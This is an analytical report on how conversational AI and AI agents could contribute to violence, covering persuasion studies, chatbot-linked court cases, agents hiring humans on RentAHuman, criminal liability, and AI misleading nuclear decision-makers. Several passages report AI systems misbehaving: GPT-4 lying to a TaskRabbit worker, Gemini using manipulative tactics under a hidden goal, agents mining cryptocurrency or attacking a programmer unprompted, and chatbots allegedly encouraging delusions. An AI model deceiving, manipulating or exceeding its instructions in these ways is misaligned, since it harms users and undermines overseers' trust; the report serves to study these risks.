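The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In the United States, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about.

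| Subject | Participants | Average change, on a 100-point scale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 UK political issues | 76,977 | 9 to 12 points with frontier models | About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| UK policies, AI against human experts | 6,923 in four experiments | 12.9 points with AI | 1.9 points remained after five to ten months |
| Conspiracy theories | 3,996 in four experiments | 13.6 points towards belief in the first experiment | Belief fell below its starting level after a correction |

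These are large effects for a single conversation. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, which suggests that it was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information, not because of any special insight into people.

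Similarly, in the 2025 experiments, giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average to their persuasive effect. This gives little support to the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each person. However, training a small open-weight model to persuade made it about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so safeguards at the largest companies can't keep persuasive AI away from everyone who might misuse it.

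People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. In the contest with human experts, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Costello and colleagues found that a GPT-4o model without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when told to argue for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against them. The difference was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting the theories and tried to do so in 97% of conversations.

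Better safeguards helped. An instruction to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

Some of the new beliefs were also easy to reverse. One participant began 49% confident in a conspiracy theory, reached 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and dropped to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. A large change in reported confidence therefore does not necessarily mean that a person has become committed to a belief.

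Opinions about election candidates moved less. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on American voters, a six-minute conversation with an AI shifted support by nearly four points, according to PsyPost. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

### From an opinion to an act

Effects on behavior are harder to study, but AI can persuade people to take small actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

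AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of the four experiments comparing AI with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either.

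None of this was dangerous, illegal or expensive. The petition study also included a mildly tedious task: participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money. AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer statistically significant without one of the eight petitions. This is weak evidence that AI's influence shrinks as the required effort grows, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who will sign a petition will do much more.

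An AI's ability to change opinions also seems partly separate from its ability to get people to act. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. But a developer clearly can't assume that a test of how well a model changes opinions also measures how well it gets people to act.

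A further analysis found that conversations with AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. If the same is true of violence, the people most at risk of being persuaded to act would be those who already sympathise with it.

There are other reasons to expect a much smaller effect on dangerous acts. Someone considering violence has to overcome fear, moral objections and the prospect of prison or death. They may also have weeks to reconsider, during which the effects of a conversation fade and friends or family may notice that something is wrong.

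However, the experiments may understate what a chatbot could do over a long period. They mostly tested a single conversation between strangers, whereas people talk to companion chatbots every day for weeks and may become attached to them. Average effects also don't show how strongly the most susceptible people respond, and those people matter most when one attacker can kill many. In the first conspiracy experiment, belief rose by 40 points or more in 7% of those who heard the case for the theory, though most of them presumably were not dangerous.

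### Testing a model for manipulation

AI developers disagree about how much attention persuasion deserves. Google DeepMind tests its models for harmful manipulation, while in 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read information cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of this group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics.

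Manipulation here meant using any of eight tactics that undermine clear thinking. In the public policy conversations, an AI grader found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. A model can therefore use these tactics without being told to, although Gemini had still been told what to make people believe.

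More manipulation usually did not make Gemini more influential. On most measures, it did about equally well with and without the instruction to manipulate. Some tactics were associated with more change in people's beliefs and others with less. Much of Gemini's influence may therefore have come from ordinary persuasion, or from a conversation being more engaging than a set of cards.

Gemini had the most influence over investments and the least over health. On one health measure, the cards did better than Gemini did without instructions to manipulate. Gemini may be more cautious about health, or the health cards, which looked like reviews from other people, may have been unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the United States on most measures.

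A developer therefore can't test a model on one subject in one country and declare it safe. Counting manipulative sentences is not enough either, because they don't reliably predict what people will do. Akbulut and colleagues also list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that researchers still need to test. Some of the most worrying court cases arose in these settings.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

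On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

The case is unusually well documented because the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and explained his conclusions in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). The dates separate most of what Chail had already decided from what the chatbot may have reinforced.

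| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Chail plans to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre in Amritsar |
| February to April 2021 | He applies to the armed forces and the defence ministry's police, in some cases to get closer to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 11 December | Sarai tells him that his purpose is to live |
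| 17 December | He tells Sarai that he believes his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
| 25 December | He surrenders to a police officer |

The chatbot cannot have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen, because he had the plan for months, and the weapon for more than three weeks, before he first used the app. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas but had the idea before he became ill.

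The chatbot, Sarai, may well have strengthened Chail's resolve. When he described his purpose on 17 December, Sarai replied "That's very wise", according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether he was psychotic both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. One, who was treating him, said his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

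The chatbot may also have given Chail a new reason to accept death. He believed he and Sarai would be together in the afterlife, and told a psychiatrist that this was quite a big motivation. On 24 December Sarai said it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death. Even this belief stemmed partly from earlier experiences, because Chail had reported seeing or hearing imaginary figures since childhood and thought Sarai was one of them.

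Yet Sarai may also have helped stop him. Chail told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered the remark of 11 December, decided that his purpose was not to kill anyone, and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. The chatbot seems to have both encouraged and discouraged him. It had no consistent aim and mostly responded to whatever he brought up.

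Later accounts have made the chatbot's role look clearer than it was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* states that the judge, Hilliard, found the chatbot's encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime. The sentencing remarks report the psychiatrists' opinions but contain no such finding. The paper also wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace. Hilliard was deciding only how responsible Chail was, so the lack of a finding about the chatbot doesn't clear it either.

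He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

### Lawsuits over later cases

The closest known allegation of an AI system directing someone towards mass violence concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot guided Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). Gavalas did not carry out an attack and later killed himself.

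The complaint, which the Miami Herald quotes, alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he had to free it from "digital captivity". If this is true, the violent plan came from the chatbot, which is an important difference from Chail's case. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and no court has yet decided whether this one is right. The full conversations would matter a great deal, because a chatbot can appear to invent a mission when it is elaborating on a story the user began.

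The other major case is the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. Victims, their families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI in the United States. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint about Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), victims and families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting her.

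OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively and that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts ChatGPT answered. So many refusals could mean that the safeguards mostly worked, or equally that she kept trying and nobody intervened.

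In early December a California judge ordered the release of the conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They may show who first brought up violence and how ChatGPT responded. If the shooter brought it up first, as Chail did, the case would be mainly about reinforcement, or about a company's failure to act on a warning sign.

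Other suits concern delusions and self-harm. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one alleging that ChatGPT stoked an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another, which alleges that the chatbot deepened the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If these allegations are true, a chatbot can make a vulnerable person's false beliefs much more dangerous, though neither allegation concerns violence against others.

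Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots persuade people to harm themselves or others. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some of them would do such harm even if chatbots had no effect. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots, or at least examine many complete conversations, including those that ended well. Google and a maker of companion chatbots settled several suits in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but settlements don't answer the question either, because a company can settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

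### Could a chatbot recruit terrorists?

Harrison Dupré's *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists* reports an early warning from Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK. In 2023, he thought it "entirely conceivable" that people would program chatbots to spread violent extremist ideology, or that chatbots would "decide" to do so. He was particularly concerned about people who act alone and look for approval online. He also pointed out that criminal law does not apply to robots.

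The first part of his warning now looks well founded. The conspiracy experiments show that some models will comply, and succeed, when told to promote harmful falsehoods. There is much less evidence for the second part, that a model could adopt an ideology and look for recruits. Gemini used some manipulative tactics without being told to, but it was pursuing a goal that researchers had given it.

One reply to Hall is that very few people are open to violence, and that those few are hard to direct. Chail, for example, spent months preparing, then sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing his plan, and gave himself up four minutes later. Someone in that state of mind might commit a sudden act of violence, but would be a poor choice for a weapons project that needs patience, skill and secrecy.

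The number of chatbot users weakens the first half of this reply more than the second. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 million people use a chatbot and that it could talk one in a million of them into serious violence. That would be 500 people, which is a frightening number. But a plotter who wants nuclear material or a dangerous microbe needs someone who can get it. If one person in 10,000 has such access, and access is unrelated to susceptibility, the expected number of people with both is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05.

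An attacker could improve those odds by targeting people with access, but would first have to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even a highly persuasive AI system may be unable to contact its targets or hold their attention. A suspicious stranger can stop replying, whereas their participants were volunteers paid to take part.

Mass persuasion is therefore more likely to produce scattered acts of violence than to staff a weapons project. No public case yet shows an AI system leading an unwilling person to carry out mass violence. The Gavalas suit alleges an attempt, and investigators may have missed other cases.

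But a plotter may not need to persuade anyone that violence is right, because deceiving or paying them may be enough.

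## Can AI agents hire people for harmful tasks, and who is then responsible?

In February 2017, Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after an attack with a banned nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Malaysian prosecutors charged two women in their twenties with murder: Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a reality TV show. The case involved no AI, but if the women were telling the truth, people can be deceived into carrying out a chemical weapon attack without knowing it.

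### What the court made of the prank

The trial judge, Azmi Ariffin, doubted the women's account. In August 2018 he pointed out that the supposed show had no hidden crew and that nobody tried to tell the target it was a joke, according to The Irish Times' *Women accused of Kim Jong Nam murder to defend charges* (2018). Without reaching a verdict, he found that prosecutors had made an initial case that the women shared an intention to kill with four people still at large, and he ordered the women to present their defence.

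The court never reached a verdict on the murder charges. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) notes that this was not an acquittal. The evidence against her was weaker than that against Huong. Three weeks later Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous weapons. DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) gives her sentence as three years and four months, including time already served. NDTV reports that she left prison the following month and was the only person convicted over the killing. Four North Korean suspects had fled Malaysia on the day Kim died, and North Korea denies any role.

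It is therefore still unclear whether the women were innocent agents. Huong's plea is only weak evidence that she knew more than she said. A murder conviction then carried a mandatory death sentence in Malaysia, so an innocent person might well have taken the deal.

The case is also a limited precedent for AI. Prosecutors accused the women of using the nerve agent, not of making it, so whoever was behind the attack already had a chemical weapon. In video shown in court, the women met two of the fugitives in person, which software cannot do.

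### Saboteurs hired online

Recruiters don't always need to meet the people they hire. European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian officers since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) cites intelligence officials who believe that Moscow now outsources much of the officers' work to people it finds online. Russia denies this.

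The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, and the think tank GLOBSEC first listed 110 incidents linked to Russia in Europe up to July 2025, including arson, sabotage and attempted attacks. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (February 2026) added 41. The researchers have identified 172 people involved in the 151 incidents, 95% of whom had no formal ties to Russian intelligence.

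The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* treats the additions as a sign that the campaign has sped up. That may be right, since 41 incidents in about seven months is more than twice the earlier rate, but some of the additions could be older cases that came to light late.

In one of the best-known cases, in March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia. But they knew they were burning down a warehouse, and someone who knows that much is plainly committing a crime, even without knowing the employer or the motive. Aisyah and Huong, by contrast, said they did not know they were attacking anyone.

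As far as anyone has shown, people did the recruiting in all these cases. A state that can already find willing strangers online would mainly recruit faster and at lower cost by using software. A small group or a lone plotter without recruiters might gain more.

### Acting without a body

The idea that an AI system could use people to carry out physical tasks is older than today's chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes recruiting human support among the things a very capable system could do if it were good at social manipulation.

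In March 2023, OpenAI described the most famous demonstration, a safety test of its model GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center. The model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model lied, and the worker solved the puzzle. But a researcher had suggested the site and helped with the steps, so the test is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a worker, not that it could organise anything by itself.

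In April 2026, Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, applied the argument to crime in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. He argues that fairly simple agents can already bring about physical crimes, because they need only a way to pay and a site where people sell their labour. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that physical crime by AI would require better robots.

Krook has no example of an agent that did this, but he cites agents that caused trouble without being told to. One published a hostile article about a programmer who had rejected its code, and another, at the Chinese company Alibaba, started mining cryptocurrency during its training. These cases make it more believable that an agent could commit a crime unprompted, but neither agent hired anyone.

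The main objection is that hired people can notice something wrong, refuse, do the job badly or call the police. The TaskRabbit worker noticed something wrong but helped anyway. The European figures also suggest that amateurs are often good enough. Of the first 110 incidents, 89 succeeded and 21 were foiled plots, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. That is an 81% success rate for the listed incidents, but the rate among all the people recruiters approached is probably much lower, because someone who ignored the offer, or took the money and disappeared, would not have produced an incident.

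The objection is much stronger for weapons that could kill thousands. Setting a fire takes little skill, whereas most novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial could not complete three harmless biology tasks in eight weeks. People with the right training are also more likely to recognise a worrying request.

A larger project also needs more helpers. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot requires 20 hired people and that each has an independent 10% chance of going to the police. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The 10% is the weakest assumption in this calculation, because people who don't suspect anything won't go to the police.

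### The RentAHuman listings

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* analysed the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a web page. The median pay offered was $25 per worker.

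Two researchers separately labelled each listing, discussed their disagreements and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 |
| Creating fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
| Fraud involving referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |
| Impersonating someone professionally | 4 | $60 an hour |
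| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 |

None of these classes involves weapons. Most of the listings were for cheap online fraud, which people have long hired each other to commit. The study cites earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of the jobs on an ordinary freelance site. Definitions of abuse differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think a site for AI agents attracts more abuse.

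The largest class is also broader than "abuse" suggests. It includes seven listings, posted by an automated system, for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours, and one for taking GPS-tagged photographs of a glacier. The researchers also labelled as security-relevant a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man in Barcelona. They were interested in what such a service could be used for, which is reasonable, but readers who see only the totals might imagine something more sinister. One listing was more troubling, because the task was to find and approach a named person in San Francisco.

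Few of the jobs made use of a worker's body at all. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place. (The study gives this as 8.3%, but 14 of 303 is less than 5%.)

#### Was an AI doing the hiring?

A programmatic listing may not come from an autonomous AI system, because a person can write a short program to post jobs, or can approve each one that an agent drafts. The share could also be too low, because software can use the ordinary web page and look like a human user.

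The researchers found signs of automation. Among programmatic listings, 42% of consecutive posts came less than a minute apart, compared with 17% of those posted through the web page. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but a person running a script would produce the same pattern. The 99 listings came from only 28 accounts, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the total. More than half of all the listings were posted in the site's first five days, when people were presumably trying it out.

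The study separates three kinds of threat by how much evidence it found for each. It found people using the site for fraud, and listings that might have come from agents exceeding their instructions, such as one from what appeared to be a coding assistant looking for someone to do part of its work. It found no case of an outsider hijacking someone else's agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads.

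#### Did anyone do the work?

Of the 37 listings marked complete, 35 showed no filled places. Across the site, workers had filled very few of the 12,049 places on offer. The study reports 0.8% in one passage and 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%, in another.

The researchers suspect that employers often got work done without paying for it. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. If this was common, some harmful tasks may have been done despite the empty records. But a single application can't establish that it was common, and many employers may have lost interest and closed their listings. The study shows that people and programs advertised dubious jobs and that thousands of people applied for jobs on the site, but not how often a worker completed a harmful one.

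#### Simple screening

The researchers also wrote seven simple screening rules, such as searches for suspicious phrases, and tested them on the same 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers counted 51 as abusive and one as a false positive.

That is an impressive result, but the six classes contain only 35 listings, and the study does not explain where the other abusive ones came from. If 35 is the right number, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms. The figures for the two researchers' agreement are also inconsistent. The study reports a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the researchers disagreed about 24 listings, which is too many for that score. With roughly 50 abusive listings, the score would be nearer 0.7. That is still decent agreement, but it means many of the labels were debatable.

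Rules also tend to do worse on new cases than on the ones used to write them. The researchers wrote these rules after labelling the listings, and reconsidered two borderline labels after the rules had flagged them. They present the rules as a minimum, not a full defence, and that modest claim is convincing. The site seems to have had no screening at the time, and even a crude filter would have caught requests for workers to open hundreds of accounts.

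Their other suggestions would help workers as well as potential victims. They want the site to accurately label who or what posted each job, limit how fast an account can post, and require a person to approve risky listings. They also want the software that connects agents to such sites to ask an agent's owner before the agent hires anyone for high-risk work.

### Innocent agents and accessories

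If an AI agent hired people for a crime, a court would have to decide who was guilty. Krook relies mainly on English law to answer this, which has two old rules for crimes committed through other people.

Under one legal doctrine, innocent agency, a court can convict someone who uses another person to commit a crime without that person knowing it, as if the user had committed the crime themselves. In a case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, unaware of the poison, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife.

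The other rule is that accessories, people who intentionally help or encourage someone else to commit a crime, can face the same charge as the person who carries it out. A little encouragement can be enough. In 1997 the Court of Appeal gave the example of a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody". Krook thinks that a human who had sent Jaswant Singh Chail the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

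Neither rule can make an AI system guilty, because the law treats it as software, without legal personality or a mind that could be guilty. The people it hires can still be guilty, because their guilt does not depend on whether the law can punish whoever gave the order. Someone who knowingly commits a burglary for an AI agent is therefore as guilty as if a person had hired them. A worker who knew nothing about the crime usually has a defence.

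### How big is the responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by a machine that its maker could neither predict nor control, so that nobody can fairly take the blame. Krook believes that AI agents which hire people will widen this gap, and introduces three scenarios:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal, such as making money, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it.
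- A crime follows from the instructions of an anonymous user, and nobody can establish what the user intended.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people, which spreads responsibility among many parties.

He then adds a scenario with a deliberate criminal working with one agent, and another with a group of users acting together. For each of the five scenarios, he assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker, which makes 20 outcomes. He finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

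This tally makes the gap look much wider than it is. Five of the 20 outcomes are for the AI agent itself, which the law would treat as a tool and not convict. Victims care whether anyone is responsible for the crime, and one guilty person is enough for that. If the anonymous user intended the crime, they are already guilty under the law, and the problem is that the police can't find them. Malaysia had much the same difficulty with the four suspects who fled.

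The real gap in criminal liability is narrower and arises when the user wanted something lawful, the workers suspected nothing, and neither the user nor the developer was careless enough to be criminally negligent. Even then, a victim might be able to sue for compensation, because a civil negligence claim does not require the extreme carelessness that criminal negligence does.

Parts of Krook's account of English law are also out of date. He writes that people who assist a crime, without encouraging it, are liable only if the crime goes ahead. But under the Serious Crime Act 2007, assisting a crime can be an offence even if nobody commits it. He also relies on the rule that a person can be guilty of an accomplice's further crime because they foresaw that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee* (2016) and now treats foresight only as evidence of intent. The first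 correction narrows the gap, but the second widens it somewhat because a user who merely foresaw that an agent might go further is harder to convict.

### Strict liability

To close the gap, Krook relies heavily on strict liability, which makes people responsible for harm without proof that they intended it or were careless. He would apply it to users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and to developers whose systems endanger society on a large scale. He also proposes a separate offence for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, though he acknowledges that it could apply to researchers who do so for good reasons.

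Krook draws on existing laws about dangerous things. In Britain, someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species can be liable for the harm it does even if they took every care, and chemical companies can be liable for pollution they did not intend. Krook would treat a user who releases an agent known to be dangerous a bit like the keeper of an escaped animal. He recognises that this would not help if the agent had never shown any sign of danger, which is often the situation in which the gap arises.

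For developers, he borrows an idea from Australian law, in which judges can infer a company's state of mind from how it runs its business. A company that released an agent after almost no safety testing could then count as reckless, even if no single employee had made a reckless decision. This would be separate from the duties that some statutes now place on AI developers.

He rejects punishing the AI itself. If a court banned one copy of a model, the user could start again in a new chat. Banning the whole model would also end millions of harmless uses.

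### People who choose not to know

One reply to Krook is that existing law already deals with most of this. Courts have long judged people who claim they didn't know what they were part of. In English law, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out can be treated as if they knew it. Krook accepts that a worker's "don't ask questions" approach might be enough to establish guilt.

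A German case shows how finely courts can draw such distinctions. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart tried three Ukrainian men over two parcels containing GPS trackers they had sent to Ukraine in March 2025. Prosecutors said the men were scouting a delivery company's routes for Russian intelligence and planned to send incendiary parcels later. Associated Press' *Ukrainian convicted of espionage in Germany gets prison* (2026) reports that the court convicted one man and sentenced him to a year and three months in prison, but acquitted the other two.

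The verdicts depended on what each man knew. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Für Russland spioniert?* (2026) reports that the convicted man knew the trackers were the purpose of the shipment, had behaved secretively and expected payment. The judges also thought he could tell that the order came from a Russian state body. The other two had received no money and knew little about the people behind the request. The court found no proof that they had even considered that they might be helping Russian intelligence. It also found too little evidence of any plan to send incendiary parcels. The verdict was still open to appeal when the newspaper reported it.

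The court therefore did not need a confession, or proof that the convicted man had been told everything. But the accounts differ on what he knew. In the Associated Press version, he "must have known" that the parcels could serve to spy on targets for sabotage, which describes knowledge that a court infers from the evidence. In the German report, the judge said only that he could have known. Taken literally, that is closer to carelessness, and a law that punished people for everything they could have known would reach many more workers. The written judgment would therefore matter a great deal to anyone using the case as a guide to AI.

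Ordinary law also works well for the London fire, since nobody needs to know who is paying to know that arson is a crime. It works less well for the killing of Kim Jong-nam. The judge was prepared to infer an intention to kill from the circumstances, but the prosecution ended in a dropped charge and a plea bargain, with the suspected organisers out of reach. Krook warns of a similar problem with AI, where police may look for ways to blame the hired worker if that is the only person they can identify.

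Strict liability would make that temptation worse. A broad version might have made the two men acquitted in Stuttgart guilty simply for helping. Krook would limit strict liability to commonly known risks, and expects courts to demand more care from people who deal with AI agents as the dangers become familiar. But workers can take more care with an AI employer only if they know the employer is an AI. RentAHuman recorded the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

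The argument for stricter liability is stronger for companies. If a user asked for something lawful, the workers had no reason for suspicion and the agent devised the crime itself, the doctrine of wilful blindness does not make the user or the workers liable. The threat of punishment could not have deterred them either, because they did not know that a crime was under way. The developer, however, could have tested the agent before releasing it, and the marketplace could have checked the job before advertising it. It would still be hard to decide how much to demand of these companies, since even careful developers have not built safeguards that nobody can get round.

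## Could AI mislead the people who guard or command nuclear weapons?

A plotter who hires strangers online still has to find someone who can get near a weapon. Guards, technicians and officers may already have that access, while a head of state can order a weapon's use and an adviser can influence that order. AI could mislead these people if someone used it to deceive them, for example with forged messages or a faked voice, or if a system they trusted was wrong without anyone intending harm.

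### Deliberate deception

Specialists at the 2025 workshops on nuclear security named manipulating people and systems as one of three AI capabilities that concerned them. The Frontier Model Forum describes this capability only in general terms. AI might produce realistic but false messages or operating data to deceive staff, or help find employees who could become insider threats. The Forum's list covers civilian sites. The Forum calls it preliminary and notes that other critical infrastructure faces the same problem.

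The evidence that AI helps deceive people is stronger outside the nuclear field. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) concludes that AI has made it easier to manipulate people in convincing and personalized ways, and on a large scale. It also notes that criminals already use AI-made material for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message, but the call reassured them.

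Nuclear organisations are harder to deceive in this way because they try to ensure that nobody can do anything so serious alone. Military orders also carry authentication codes, so a perfect imitation of a president's voice would not be enough. There is no publicly known case of AI-made deception leading nuclear staff to hand over material or act on a false order, though a government might well keep such a case secret.

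Cultivating an insider takes longer because it requires winning the person's trust over weeks or months. An AI system could keep up conversations with many people at once. But staff with security clearances are harder to persuade than the volunteers in persuasion experiments, because employers train them to report strangers who take an unusual interest in them. AI may therefore greatly reduce the effort each attempt takes without making it much more likely to work.

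Codes do less to protect political leaders and their advisers, who also form their views from the news and conversations. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a hoax story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. No crisis followed, and the hoax did not need AI. A more convincing fake during a real crisis could be much more dangerous.

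### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-documented recent error by a trusted system occurred in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. A false report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

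*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

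The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An officer who would have doubted a chatbot's answer had less reason to doubt a document in the usual format, and may not have known that AI helped write it. Combining the sources also made them harder to check against each other. CNN found that systems and safety procedures vary across the military, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

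The account relies on four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that it could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, American forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating. But the case shows that a wrong answer from a chatbot can set armed forces moving, even when people make every decision.

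### Stanislav Petrov and the machine's warning

The most famous example of a person distrusting a machine's nuclear warning dates from 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The centre's computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people on board.

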